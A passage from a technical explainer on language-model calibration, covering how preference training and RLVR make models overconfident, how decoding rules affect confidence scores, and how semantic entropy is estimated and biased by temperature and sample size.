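where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

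β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π\*(y)]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore π\*, so each answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a model gives two possible answers to a question probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, its odds are multiplied by e², or 7.39. They rise from 1.5:1 to 11.1:1, which is a probability of 92%. The probability would be 80% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but they clearly pull probability toward the answer with the higher reward.

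A reward gap of 1 is a fairly mild preference. The usual loss for reward models treats the gap as the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, so a gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. Even if the reference model gave both answers 50%, the optimum at β = 0.5 would give that answer 88%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this kind of excess "preference collapse". They argue that it carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20.

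DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. Xie and colleagues point out that its loss depends only on how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Nothing in the loss ties either probability to a frequency.

This kind of sharpening is harmful only if the reward carries too little information about which answer is correct. Suppose the first answer is right on 60% of questions like the one above. If the reward always favors the first answer, perhaps because it sounds more familiar, the model is 92% confident but only 60% accurate. If the reward always favors the correct answer, the model gives that answer 92% when it was originally more likely and 83% when it wasn't, so the model is always right and slightly underconfident. A real reward model falls between these cases, probably closer to the first on questions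 that its raters couldn't judge. A single temperature can't reverse this shift exactly, because temperature rescales log-odds while a reward gap adds to them.

### Rewards for sounding sure

The reward can also favor confident wording directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected responses. They made two copies of the same response and attached a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the response. When the researchers attached the high confidence score to the rejected response and the low one to the preferred response, the reward models picked the rejected response much more often than before.

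On a set of common-sense questions, language models wrote a range of confidence scores before training with DPO or PPO (the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and, as expected, mostly high ones afterward. The formula above may explain this shift. If "9 out of 10" earns a reward 1 higher than "3 out of 10" for the same answer, then at β = 0.5 the odds of writing the higher number rather than the lower one grow about sevenfold.

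Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence, so their experiment provides little evidence about token probabilities. A reward for confident wording can raise the confidence number a model writes without changing the probability of its answer. Fitting the reward model to responses with explicit confidence scores reduced the bias, but this requires retraining.

### Rewards for being right

RLVR replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, so confident wording earns nothing. It might therefore seem safer for calibration. But a reward for correctness still gives the model no reason to express doubt. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and nothing in the question shows which case applies. A model that gives the first answer with probability p earns an average reward of

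0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest at p = 1, whereas cross-entropy would be lowest at p = 0.6. Ordinary exam scoring creates the same incentive. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always better.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed this process in a real training run. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode turned off, on mathematics problems using GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was almost equally confident in all its answers. The part of the ECE that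 comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Accuracy also improved, so some of the added confidence was justified.

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that the objective has this effect by design. Unless training includes a term that rewards variety, any mixture of correct solutions would earn the same reward, so they overstate the result when they say that an optimum puts all the probability on one. The difference hardly matters for sampled confidence. If a problem has one correct result, every such mixture leads to it, and agreement among samples reaches 100% on the training problems. That confidence is justified on problems the model has learned to solve, but similar new problems also get near-certain answers, and some of those are wrong.

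The model in this experiment had already been through post-training, including reinforcement learning, and was already very overconfident at the start. The result therefore measures the effect of additional RLVR and doesn't show how much of the original 0.312 came from earlier stages.

### Whether instruction tuning is to blame

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues found instead that instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses, generally made calibration worse, and that subsequent RLHF did no significant further harm. They studied LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. The studies differ in what they compared and in which kind of confidence they measured.

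| Study | Comparison | Confidence measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, then instruction tuning, then RLHF | Probability of a single token | Instruction tuning harmful, little change from RLHF |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B, then fine-tuning, then DPO | Share of 50 samples with the same meaning | DPO version clearly the worst |
| Leng and colleagues | Fine-tuned models, then PPO or DPO | Stated confidence from 0 to 10 | Scores move to the top of the scale |
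| Ma and colleagues | Post-trained Qwen3-8B, then more RLVR | Token confidence | Mean rises from about 0.88 to above 0.98 |

Zhu and colleagues scored single tokens: the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in Wikipedia, and the letter of an exam answer. The probabilities of these tokens can fail to show a change in how the model distributes probability over whole answers. They can also change with style alone, an effect that grouping answers by meaning would remove. Zhu and colleagues also compared the RLHF model with an instruction-tuned one whose calibration had already suffered, which left less room for further damage to appear.

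Their RLHF run also used a gentle method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the same paper, instruction tuning with LoRA did less harm than training all the parameters. The finding that RLHF is nearly harmless may therefore partly reflect the training method, and it shouldn't be assumed to hold for the long reinforcement learning runs behind current models.

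Instruction tuning can damage calibration even though it uses the same cross-entropy loss that calibrates base models, probably because the loss calibrates a model to the data it trains on. Zhu and colleagues found the most harm from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 examples. A more varied set written by volunteers did less harm. On MMLU, the model trained on it was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, but its calibration worsened in later passes. This looks like overfitting to a small and narrow dataset.

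Xie and colleagues ran an experiment that supports this reading. They took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned it on data from the seven tasks they would test it on. For the harder tasks, they trained it on its own correct solutions. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO on the same data made confidence less reliable. Fine-tuning can damage or restore calibration, depending on whether its data resemble the questions the model will face. You can't tell which has happened just from a developer's description of a model as "instruction-tuned".

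### A check on a base and post-trained pair

When a developer has released both versions of a model, a user can measure the combined effect of post-training in an afternoon. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, provide a good design. It separates the effect of training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. A version for one's own questions has five steps:

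1. Collect about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, as close as possible to the intended use.
2. Give each question to the base model as plain text ending in "Answer:". Read the raw log-probabilities of the option letters at T = 1, convert them to probabilities and rescale these to sum to 1.
3. Give the post-trained model exactly the same text and read the letters in the same way.
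4. Repeat this with the post-trained model's chat template, placing "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's reply so that the letter comes next.
5. For each of the three runs, compute the accuracy, the average probability of the chosen letter, the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues obtained these ECEs for six pairs of models on MMLU:

| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
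|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The template raised ECE by another 0.027 and accuracy by another 1.1 points. After post-training, the larger model in every family was better calibrated than the smaller one, but the differences between families were just as large, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. With its template, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, which is about what a model with that error rate would score if it were nearly certain of every answer.

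Small differences in such a test mean little, because with 1,000 questions spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. Resampling the questions with replacement a few hundred times and recomputing the scores each time shows how much the scores vary.

The most telling comparison uses only the questions on which both models choose the same letter. Their accuracy on these is identical, so if the base model is calibrated there, any higher confidence in the post-trained model is overconfidence. Comparing the two models' AUROCs over all the questions shows whether post-training has also damaged the ranking of answers by confidence, which relabeling the scores can't repair. The ranking often remains reasonably good. The five post-trained models that Xie and colleagues examined had average ECEs from 0.11 to 0.26, but their average AUROCs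 were between 0.75 and 0.81.

For open questions, the user can instead follow Nakkiran and colleagues by drawing 50 samples per question from each model at T = 1 without truncation, grouping them by meaning, and using the share of the largest group as the confidence. The prompt should contain a few example answers and ask for a direct reply, because a base model that reasons first may look underconfident for the reason given above. With 50 samples, a share of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. This error averages out over a few hundred questions, but the figure for any single question is imprecise.

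The check isn't possible for most commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions. A base model from another company can partly stand in for the missing one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used Gemma-3-12B as the reference for OpenAI's GPT-4o and reduced its ECE from 0.21 to 0.07.

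## Choosing how the scored answer is generated

A confidence score belongs to one particular answer, and different decoding rules can give different answers to the same question. Suppose someone asks which river flows through Vienna. A model (with invented odds) starts with "Danube" with probability 0.40 and with "The" with probability 0.60. After "The", it gives "Rhine" 0.40, "Elbe" 0.30 and "Danube" 0.30. The full answers then have these probabilities:

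| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Danube | 0.40 |
| The Rhine | 0.24 |
| The Elbe | 0.18 |
| The Danube | 0.18 |

Greedy decoding picks "The" and then "Rhine", so it gives a wrong answer whose probability is 0.24. Yet samples at T = 1 would name the Danube 58% of the time.

### Four ways to search for an answer

Greedy decoding, also called greedy search, never revisits a token it has chosen, so in the example it could not go back and choose "Danube". Beam search keeps several partial answers at once, extends each with every possible token, and retains the few with the highest total probability. If it kept two partial answers, it would have both "Danube" and "The" after the first step and would finally output "Danube", the most likely string. Diverse beam search divides the partial answers into groups and penalizes groups for resembling each other. According to *The Probabilistic Structure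 of Large Language Models* (2026), beam search does poorly on open-ended text, and most conversational systems no longer use it.

Contrastive search discourages repetition. Among the few most likely tokens, it picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) × probability − α × similarity

where similarity compares the model's internal representation of the token with those of all earlier tokens and takes the closest match. Suppose α is 0.4 and two candidates have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 and similarities of 0.90 and 0.30. Their scores are −0.06 and 0.12, so the less likely token wins.

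Contrastive decoding uses a second, much smaller model. It scores each token as

(1 − β) × logit from the large model − β × logit from the small model

and considers only tokens that the large model finds reasonably likely. A token does well if the large model favors it more than the small one does. These scores guide the choice of token, but they are no longer the large model's probabilities.

### Which rule gives the most useful confidence scores

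The main comparison of these rules comes from Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*. They measured how well confidence scores identify bad outputs using the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, an evaluator discards outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, define the ratio from the areas under the resulting curves:

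PRR = (area for the score − area for random discarding) / (area for perfect discarding − area for random discarding)

Suppose two of four answers are right, and the evaluator discards up to two answers, one at a time. Random discarding leaves accuracy at 50% on average. With a perfect score, the evaluator discards the wrong answers first, raising accuracy to 67% and then 100%, which is 17 and 50 points above random. With a score that leads the evaluator to discard a wrong answer and then a right one, accuracy rises to 67% and falls back to 50%, which is 17 and 0 points above random. PRR is this score's total gain over random divided by the perfect score's total gain, here 17/67, or about 0.25. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that the evaluator tends to discard the better outputs first. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on ranking, but it also works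 when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Zephyr and Qwen2.5 families on four tasks: factual questions (TriviaQA), one-sentence news summaries (XSum), German-to-English translation (WMT19) and short programs (HumanEval). The table gives the average PRR, multiplied by 100, when the confidence score is the probability of the whole output. The average covers seven quality measures, three of them for translation.

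| Decoding rule | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 24.6 | 23.6 | 30.5 | 26.9 |
| Contrastive search | 24.5 | 24.0 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Beam search | 23.5 | 14.0 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Diverse beam search | 15.9 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 13.9 |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.1 | −19.1 | not tested | −12.2 |

The paper concludes that contrastive search is best on average. For Llama 2, it prints averages of 21.55 for contrastive search and 20.95 for greedy search, but its own results by task average 24.5 and 24.6, which puts greedy search very slightly ahead. Contrastive search does lead on the other three models, but only by 0.4 to 1.0 points. On Llama 3, most of that lead comes from the programming task, which has only 164 problems and a standard error of 8 to 10 points. Contrastive search also had a setting to tune for each task, while greedy search had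 none.

A small benefit is plausible because repetition can make a model overconfident, and contrastive search produced the least repetitive text overall. But a lead this small is a weak reason to change decoding rules.

The differences on individual tasks are much larger and go in both directions, so a good result on one task or model is a poor guide to results on another. For Llama 3, beam search raised the PRR on summaries from 15 to 38 by one quality measure but cut it from 82 to 48 on translation. For Llama 2, contrastive decoding raised the PRR on translation from 19 to 50 by one measure but cut it from 63 to 16 on factual questions. For Llama 3, contrastive decoding cut the translation PRR from 82 to −57 by another measure.

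A higher PRR can also come with worse outputs. On Llama 2, contrastive decoding gave a higher PRR for translation than greedy search, but its translations scored lower on all three quality measures.

Part of the variation comes from the scores rather than the answers. Hashimoto and colleagues computed confidence from the values each rule produced, which can be far from the model's own probabilities. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, the average negative log-probability was 8 under greedy search and 1,752 under diverse beam search. For SLED, a rule that adjusts the logits using the model's earlier layers, it was −1,721, which would require a probability above 1. Feeding the finished answer back into the model and reading its raw log-probabilities avoids this problem. The experiment doesn't show how the rules would compare after that correction.

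The pattern was different in a version of Llama 3 that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, where beam search gave better PRRs in more cases than it did after RLHF. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that RLHF makes the token probabilities overconfident, so that beam search finds poor outputs with high scores. But the better ranking on the fine-tuned model is of little use, because beam search also made its answers much worse. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 48% to 8%, and the quality score on factual questions fell from 53 to 17.

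RLHF lowered PRR on factual questions and tended to raise it on translation, while DPO raised PRR in fewer cases. These results are compatible with the overconfidence described earlier, because PRR measures only ranking.

### When sampling makes the answer worse

Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a small test of random sampling on Llama 2 and found nearly the same PRR as with greedy search. The stronger argument for greedy search is accuracy. In the earlier four-answer example, greedy search is right 60% of the time, compared with only 43.5% (the sum of the squared probabilities) for sampling at T = 1, which often picks an answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

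Errors can accumulate over a longer answer. Vashurin and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and found that switching from greedy search to a single sample at T = 1 lowered accuracy from 59% to 43% on MMLU and from 55% to 23% on GSM8K, whose mathematics problems require several steps. Drawing several samples and choosing the most probable string raised GSM8K accuracy only to 26%, or to 43% with a length correction.

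Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, derive conditions under which greedy search is the best choice. Roughly, the model's top answer must be clearly more probable than the others, and its probability must be well calibrated. On questions about charts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 83.1% right with greedy search, at most 81.4% with beam search and 76.1% with sampling at T = 1. On one exam, though, LLaVA-1.5, an older model whose top answers were less well calibrated, did slightly better with top-p sampling than with greedy search. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons before answering, scored 59.8% on the same exam with beam search and 54.1% with greedy search.

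*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sampling helps most on reasoning tasks where the model is unsure, since several continuations could be valid there. The researchers fed models the reference solutions one token at a time and recorded where each correct next token ranked in the model's distribution. When a small Qwen model gave its top token a probability above 0.8, that token was correct 90.7% of the time and the second-ranked token 3.9% of the time. When the top probability was low, tokens at every rank had low accuracy. This method counts any departure from the reference as an error, even a harmless change of wording, so it understates how many continuations would work.

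A second experiment avoids that problem by grading final answers. Li and colleagues sampled only at steps where the top token's probability fell within a chosen range, used greedy search at all other steps, and took a majority vote over the resulting answers. The largest gains came from sampling at steps where the top probability was between 0.3 and 0.6. Sampling only at the least confident steps didn't improve accuracy and added few new answers, so sampling lower-ranked tokens at those steps mostly adds errors.

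Li and colleagues turned this into a rule that samples normally but takes the top token whenever its probability is below 0.3. With 32 votes on GSM8K, the rule raised accuracy by about 2 points on Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and made no difference on one with 3 billion. With OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on the 2024 AIME, it raised the share of correct samples from 48.7% to 55.2%, but the accuracy of the majority vote over 32 samples stayed at 92.6%.

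The rule may improve answers, but it is unsuitable for measuring uncertainty. It forces the same choice across samples exactly where the model is least certain, so the samples agree more often even though the model's knowledge has not increased.

Temperatures up to 1.0 do little harm to most instruction-tuned models. La Rosa tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Twelve kept their accuracy up to 1.0, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points. Each task had only 50 questions, but drops this large are well beyond chance. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, likewise found that two instruction-tuned models kept their arithmetic accuracy from greedy search to a temperature of 1.0. A base model fell from 5.8% to 3.8%, but this is weak evidence because its accuracy was so low. On clinical questions,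 *Mind the Gap* (2025) found little change between 0.6 and 1.0 except in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model that lost both accuracy and calibration.

La Rosa's six fragile models lost performance at high temperature because they more often ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Truncation sampling recovered most of the loss. If an evaluator drops the failed outputs and computes sampled confidence from agreement among the rest, the score can look normal even when most of the samples are unusable.

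Sampling at a fixed temperature can also make comparisons between models misleading. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that training can sharpen a model's distribution, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. One model may therefore score better than another only because its samples vary less. Greedy accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on temperature.

### Confidence from samples, answer from greedy search

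A common practice is to show the user a greedy answer with a confidence score computed from separate samples at T = 1. The score can be misleading for that answer when it describes the samples as a group. In the Vienna example, the most common sampled answer is the Danube, at 58%. Attaching that figure to the greedy answer, the Rhine, gives it a confidence more than twice its actual probability of 24%. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, because it measures how much the samples disagree, not whether they support the displayed answer.

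*Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Quantification in Natural Language Generation* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested entropy scores computed from samples on questions that require combining several facts. It separated cases in which at least one sample supported the greedy answer from cases in which none did. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, the AUROC of an entropy score was 0.72 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, which is worse than chance. For Qwen3-14B on the same dataset, it was 0.69 in both groups. A likely explanation for the below-chance result is that the samples sometimes agree on a different answer, so the entropy is low and the unsupported greedy answer appears reliable.

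Lin and colleagues' simplest remedy is to add the greedy answer to the samples before computing entropy. This guarantees that the answer is represented but may barely change the score. If all ten samples are "the Danube" and the greedy answer is "the Rhine", the entropy of the eleven answers is only 0.30 nats, out of a possible 2.40. Comparing the samples directly with the greedy answer is better, and here gives a confidence of 0 out of 10. Vashurin and colleagues found that measuring agreement with the displayed answer reliably beat averaging agreement over all pairs of samples.

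A greedy answer can be combined with samples at T = 1 when the score is the share of samples that match the answer in meaning. This share estimates the probability that the undistorted model assigns to the answer and, if the model is calibrated over meanings, the chance that the answer is right. Any test of the score must use the same pairing and grade the greedy answer, not the most common sample. Entropy is still useful for other decisions, such as whether to send a doubtful question to a person before showing any answer.

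### Reasonable defaults

- For short factual answers and multiple-choice questions, use greedy search. It is usually at least as accurate as a single sample, and it has no settings to tune.
- Score the finished answer with the model's raw log-probabilities at T = 1, because beam and contrastive methods can return scores that aren't probabilities.
- When sampled confidence accompanies a greedy answer, report the share of T = 1 samples that match it, so that the score and the answer refer to the same thing.
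- If a hosted model allows only sampling at T = 1, draw several answers, show the most common one and report its share. A single draw may be an answer that the model rarely gives.
- Keep the temperature at or below 1.0 when generating the answer, and count outputs that hit the length limit or state no answer. A rise in that count reveals a collapse without requiring any correct answers.
- Use beam search, contrastive search or contrastive decoding only if it beats greedy search on the intended model and task, in both accuracy and PRR. The published results vary too much to carry over.

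These defaults use the model's probabilities as they are. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) instead correct the probabilities before using them to choose the answer. The correction requires a set of questions with known answers.

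## Sampling several answers to measure uncertainty

The share of samples that match a displayed answer scores only that answer. To learn whether a model has any settled answer to a question, a user can measure how widely its samples spread across different meanings. The best-known measure of this spread is semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended it in 2024 to models that return only text.

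### How to compute semantic entropy

1. Draw N answers to the same question at a temperature above zero.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. A second language model usually makes this judgment, with the question as context.
3. Estimate the probability of each group.
4. Take the entropy of these probabilities.

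Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "The Danube, which also flows through Budapest" entails "the Danube", but the shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one, so the two form separate groups.

There are two ways to estimate a group's probability. The likelihood-weighted version adds up the model's probabilities for the distinct strings in the group, then rescales the groups' totals so they sum to 1. The counting version, also called discrete semantic entropy, divides the number of answers in the group by N. It needs no log-probabilities, so it works with any hosted model that allows repeated sampling.

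Take the question about the river through Vienna, where the model gives "Danube" a probability of 0.40, "The Rhine" 0.24, "The Elbe" 0.18 and "The Danube" 0.18. Five samples might come out like this:

| Group | Samples | Counting | Likelihood-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube | "Danube" twice, "The Danube" once | 3/5 = 0.60 | (0.40 + 0.18)/0.82 = 0.71 |
| The Rhine | "The Rhine" twice | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.24/0.82 = 0.29 |
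| **Entropy (nats)** | | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The weighted version includes "Danube" only once, because its probability of 0.40 already reflects how often the model samples it. The entropy of the four strings is 1.33 nats across the model's full distribution, and grouping the two wordings of the Danube answer reduces it to 0.97. Both estimates fall below 0.97 because the Elbe never appeared among the five samples.

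Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and found that it predicted errors on question-answering datasets better than the entropy of strings did. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gave the highest AUROC. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1, with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50, and graded a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of strings.

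Most of this gain seems to come from grouping the answers, however the groups are weighted. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs for several scores computed from five samples per question. For the three models that returned likelihoods, the averages over four datasets are 0.68 for the entropy of strings, 0.74 for both versions of semantic entropy, and 0.73 for the number of groups, so a user without log-probabilities loses very little.

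### Temperature and top-p

The temperatures used in the two original papers, 0.5 and 1.0, can give very different impressions of the same model. In the earlier example, a question has four one-token answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the most likely answer is right 60% of the time.

| Setting | Probability of the leading answer | Chance that five samples all give it | Entropy (nats) |
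|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 8% | 1.03 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.63 | 10% | 0.88 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.72 | 19% | 0.80 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.83 | 39% | 0.55 |
| T = 0.5, top-p 0.9 | 0.85 | 45% | 0.42 |

At a temperature of 0.5 and top-p of 0.9, the model would give five identical answers to nearly half of such questions, so their semantic entropy would be zero. Four in ten of those unanimous answers would be wrong.

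Weighting the groups by raw probabilities removes part of this distortion. Under the same setting, a large sample contains only the two most likely answers. Their raw probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 rescale to 0.71 and 0.29, which gives an entropy of 0.61 nats instead of 0.42. But the two answers that truncation removed are still missing, and five identical samples give an entropy of zero with or without this weighting.

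To read the shares as probabilities, it is therefore best to sample at T = 1 without truncation. The choice is less clear when the score only has to rank answers. A lower temperature hides some real alternatives, but it also suppresses unlikely tokens that can spoil an answer. Cecere and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on both the model and the dataset. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, it was 0.6 on the factual questions of TriviaQA and 0.3 on the arithmetic problems of SVAMP. With the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, it was 1.0 on TriviaQA.

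Finding the best temperature takes a labeled dataset for every new combination. Cecere and colleagues propose avoiding the search by drawing each sample at a different temperature, a method they call Monte Carlo Temperature. With five samples, the temperatures are 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. They compared it with two other strategies across four models, four datasets and several uncertainty scores, and measured how far each fell short of the best single temperature:

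| Strategy | Average loss against the best temperature |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo Temperature | 3.77% |
| The fixed temperature that did best on the other models and datasets | 5.34% |
| A fixed temperature picked at random | 5.85% |

These losses are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best temperature using the test questions themselves. Mixing temperatures helps only slightly on average, but it can prevent a bad choice of temperature. For semantic entropy on Falcon-40B and SVAMP, mixing gave an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the fixed temperature carried over from other cases. Cecere and colleagues describe the method as statistically on a par with the best temperature. That description is too favorable for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where mixing scored 0.75 and the best temperature scored 0.82.

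Mixing temperatures also gives poor probability estimates. In the four-answer example, the leading answer's probability averages 0.80 over those five temperatures, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The method is suitable for flagging the most doubtful answers, but the share of samples giving each answer needs recalibration before anyone reports it as a probability.

Raising the temperature doesn't reliably improve hallucination detection either. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) varied it from 0.3 to 1.2 in *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study using OpenAI and Llama models. Higher temperatures generally produced more varied answers but did not consistently improve AUROC. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, detectors that combined semantic and token features did best at T = 1.2, with an AUROC of 0.71. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, their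 AUROC fell from 0.70 at T = 0.5 to 0.46 at T = 1.2. Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so small differences could be noise, but a drop of 0.24 probably isn't.

A higher temperature makes both right and wrong answers more varied, but the extra variety helps only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. Samples can also disagree because a question has several correct answers. One AmbigQA question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four across its samples has high semantic entropy without making any mistake.

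### How many samples to draw

With N samples, semantic entropy is highest when every sample forms its own group. Each group then has probability 1/N, and the entropy is ln N. The measured entropy therefore cannot exceed 1.61 nats with five samples, 2.30 with ten or 3.40 with thirty, however uncertain the model is.

Estimates usually fall short well before this limit because a small sample misses rare answers. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proves that the average entropy of a sample never exceeds the true value and never falls as the sample grows. For n samples and r possible answers, the shortfall is approximately (r − 1)/(2n) nats when n is large, a classical result restated in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026). In the four-answer example, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.30 nats for five samples and 0.03 for 50.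 The exact average for five samples is 0.72 nats, against a true entropy of 1.03, so the approximation already works well at that size.

Open-ended tasks have many more possible answers, so they need many more samples. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, had GPT-4o write programs for 175 contest problems at T = 1 and grouped the programs by behavior. Average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 at N = 5 to 2.23 at N = 30, then rose more slowly. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found the same pattern for formal descriptions of what a program should do. Over 161 tasks, entropy rose from 1.44 bits with five samples to 2.84 with thirty and 3.17 with fifty. The estimates were still rising, though they were well below the maximum possible entropy for those sample sizes (2.32, 4.91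 and 5.64 bits).

An entropy threshold chosen with five samples is therefore wrong for thirty. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, ln N, which puts every score between 0 and 1, but scores from different sample sizes still aren't comparable. For a question with two equally likely answers, the average normalized score for the same model is about 0.36 at N = 5 and 0.20 at N = 30. The simplest solution is to fix N and report it.

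Statistical corrections help only up to a point, and *SENECA* (2026), which proposes one for small samples, notes that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general. A common approach first estimates how many groups exist. The Good–Turing estimate is

estimated groups = K × N / (N − n₁)

where K is the number of groups in the sample and n₁ is the number that contain a single answer. In the Vienna example, three answers for the Danube and two for the Rhine give an estimate of 2 groups, while three for the Danube, one for the Rhine and one for the Elbe give 5. The true number is 3. Five identical answers always give an estimate of 1, so the formula makes no correction where a missed alternative would matter most. When Pawar and colleagues applied two such corrections to GPT-5.4, AUROC changed by at most 0.025 on any dataset.

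The bias does less harm to rankings, as long as every question gets the same number of samples. Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 samples and found that 10 gave the highest average AUROC over six text datasets, though the best number varied by dataset. Extra samples also cost money. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors in *OpenHalDet* and found that gathering the evidence often accounts for most of the cost.

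Sampled confidence is imprecise when N is small. With ten samples, the estimate of a true probability of 0.60 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. If the user reports the share of the most common answer, the figure is also too high on average, because chance helps determine which answer is most common. For two answers with probability 0.50 each, the average share of the most common answer is 0.69 with five samples, 0.62 with ten and 0.56 with fifty. Estimating that answer's share from a new set of samples removes this bias.

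### Grouping mistakes

Every score of this kind depends on judging whether two answers mean the same thing. If answers with the same meaning are split into several groups, the model looks less certain than it is. Merging answers with different meanings is more dangerous, because it makes the model look more certain than it is and can hide a mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. Pawar and colleagues used a method that needs less compute, which turns each answer into a vector and groups answers whose vectors are similar enough. The similarity threshold ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the dataset. The method processes answers in order and compares each one with the first member of every existing group, so the result can depend on the order. Suppose answer B is similar to both A and C, but A and C aren't similar to each other. If A comes first, B joins it and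 C starts a new group, but if B comes first, all three end up together.

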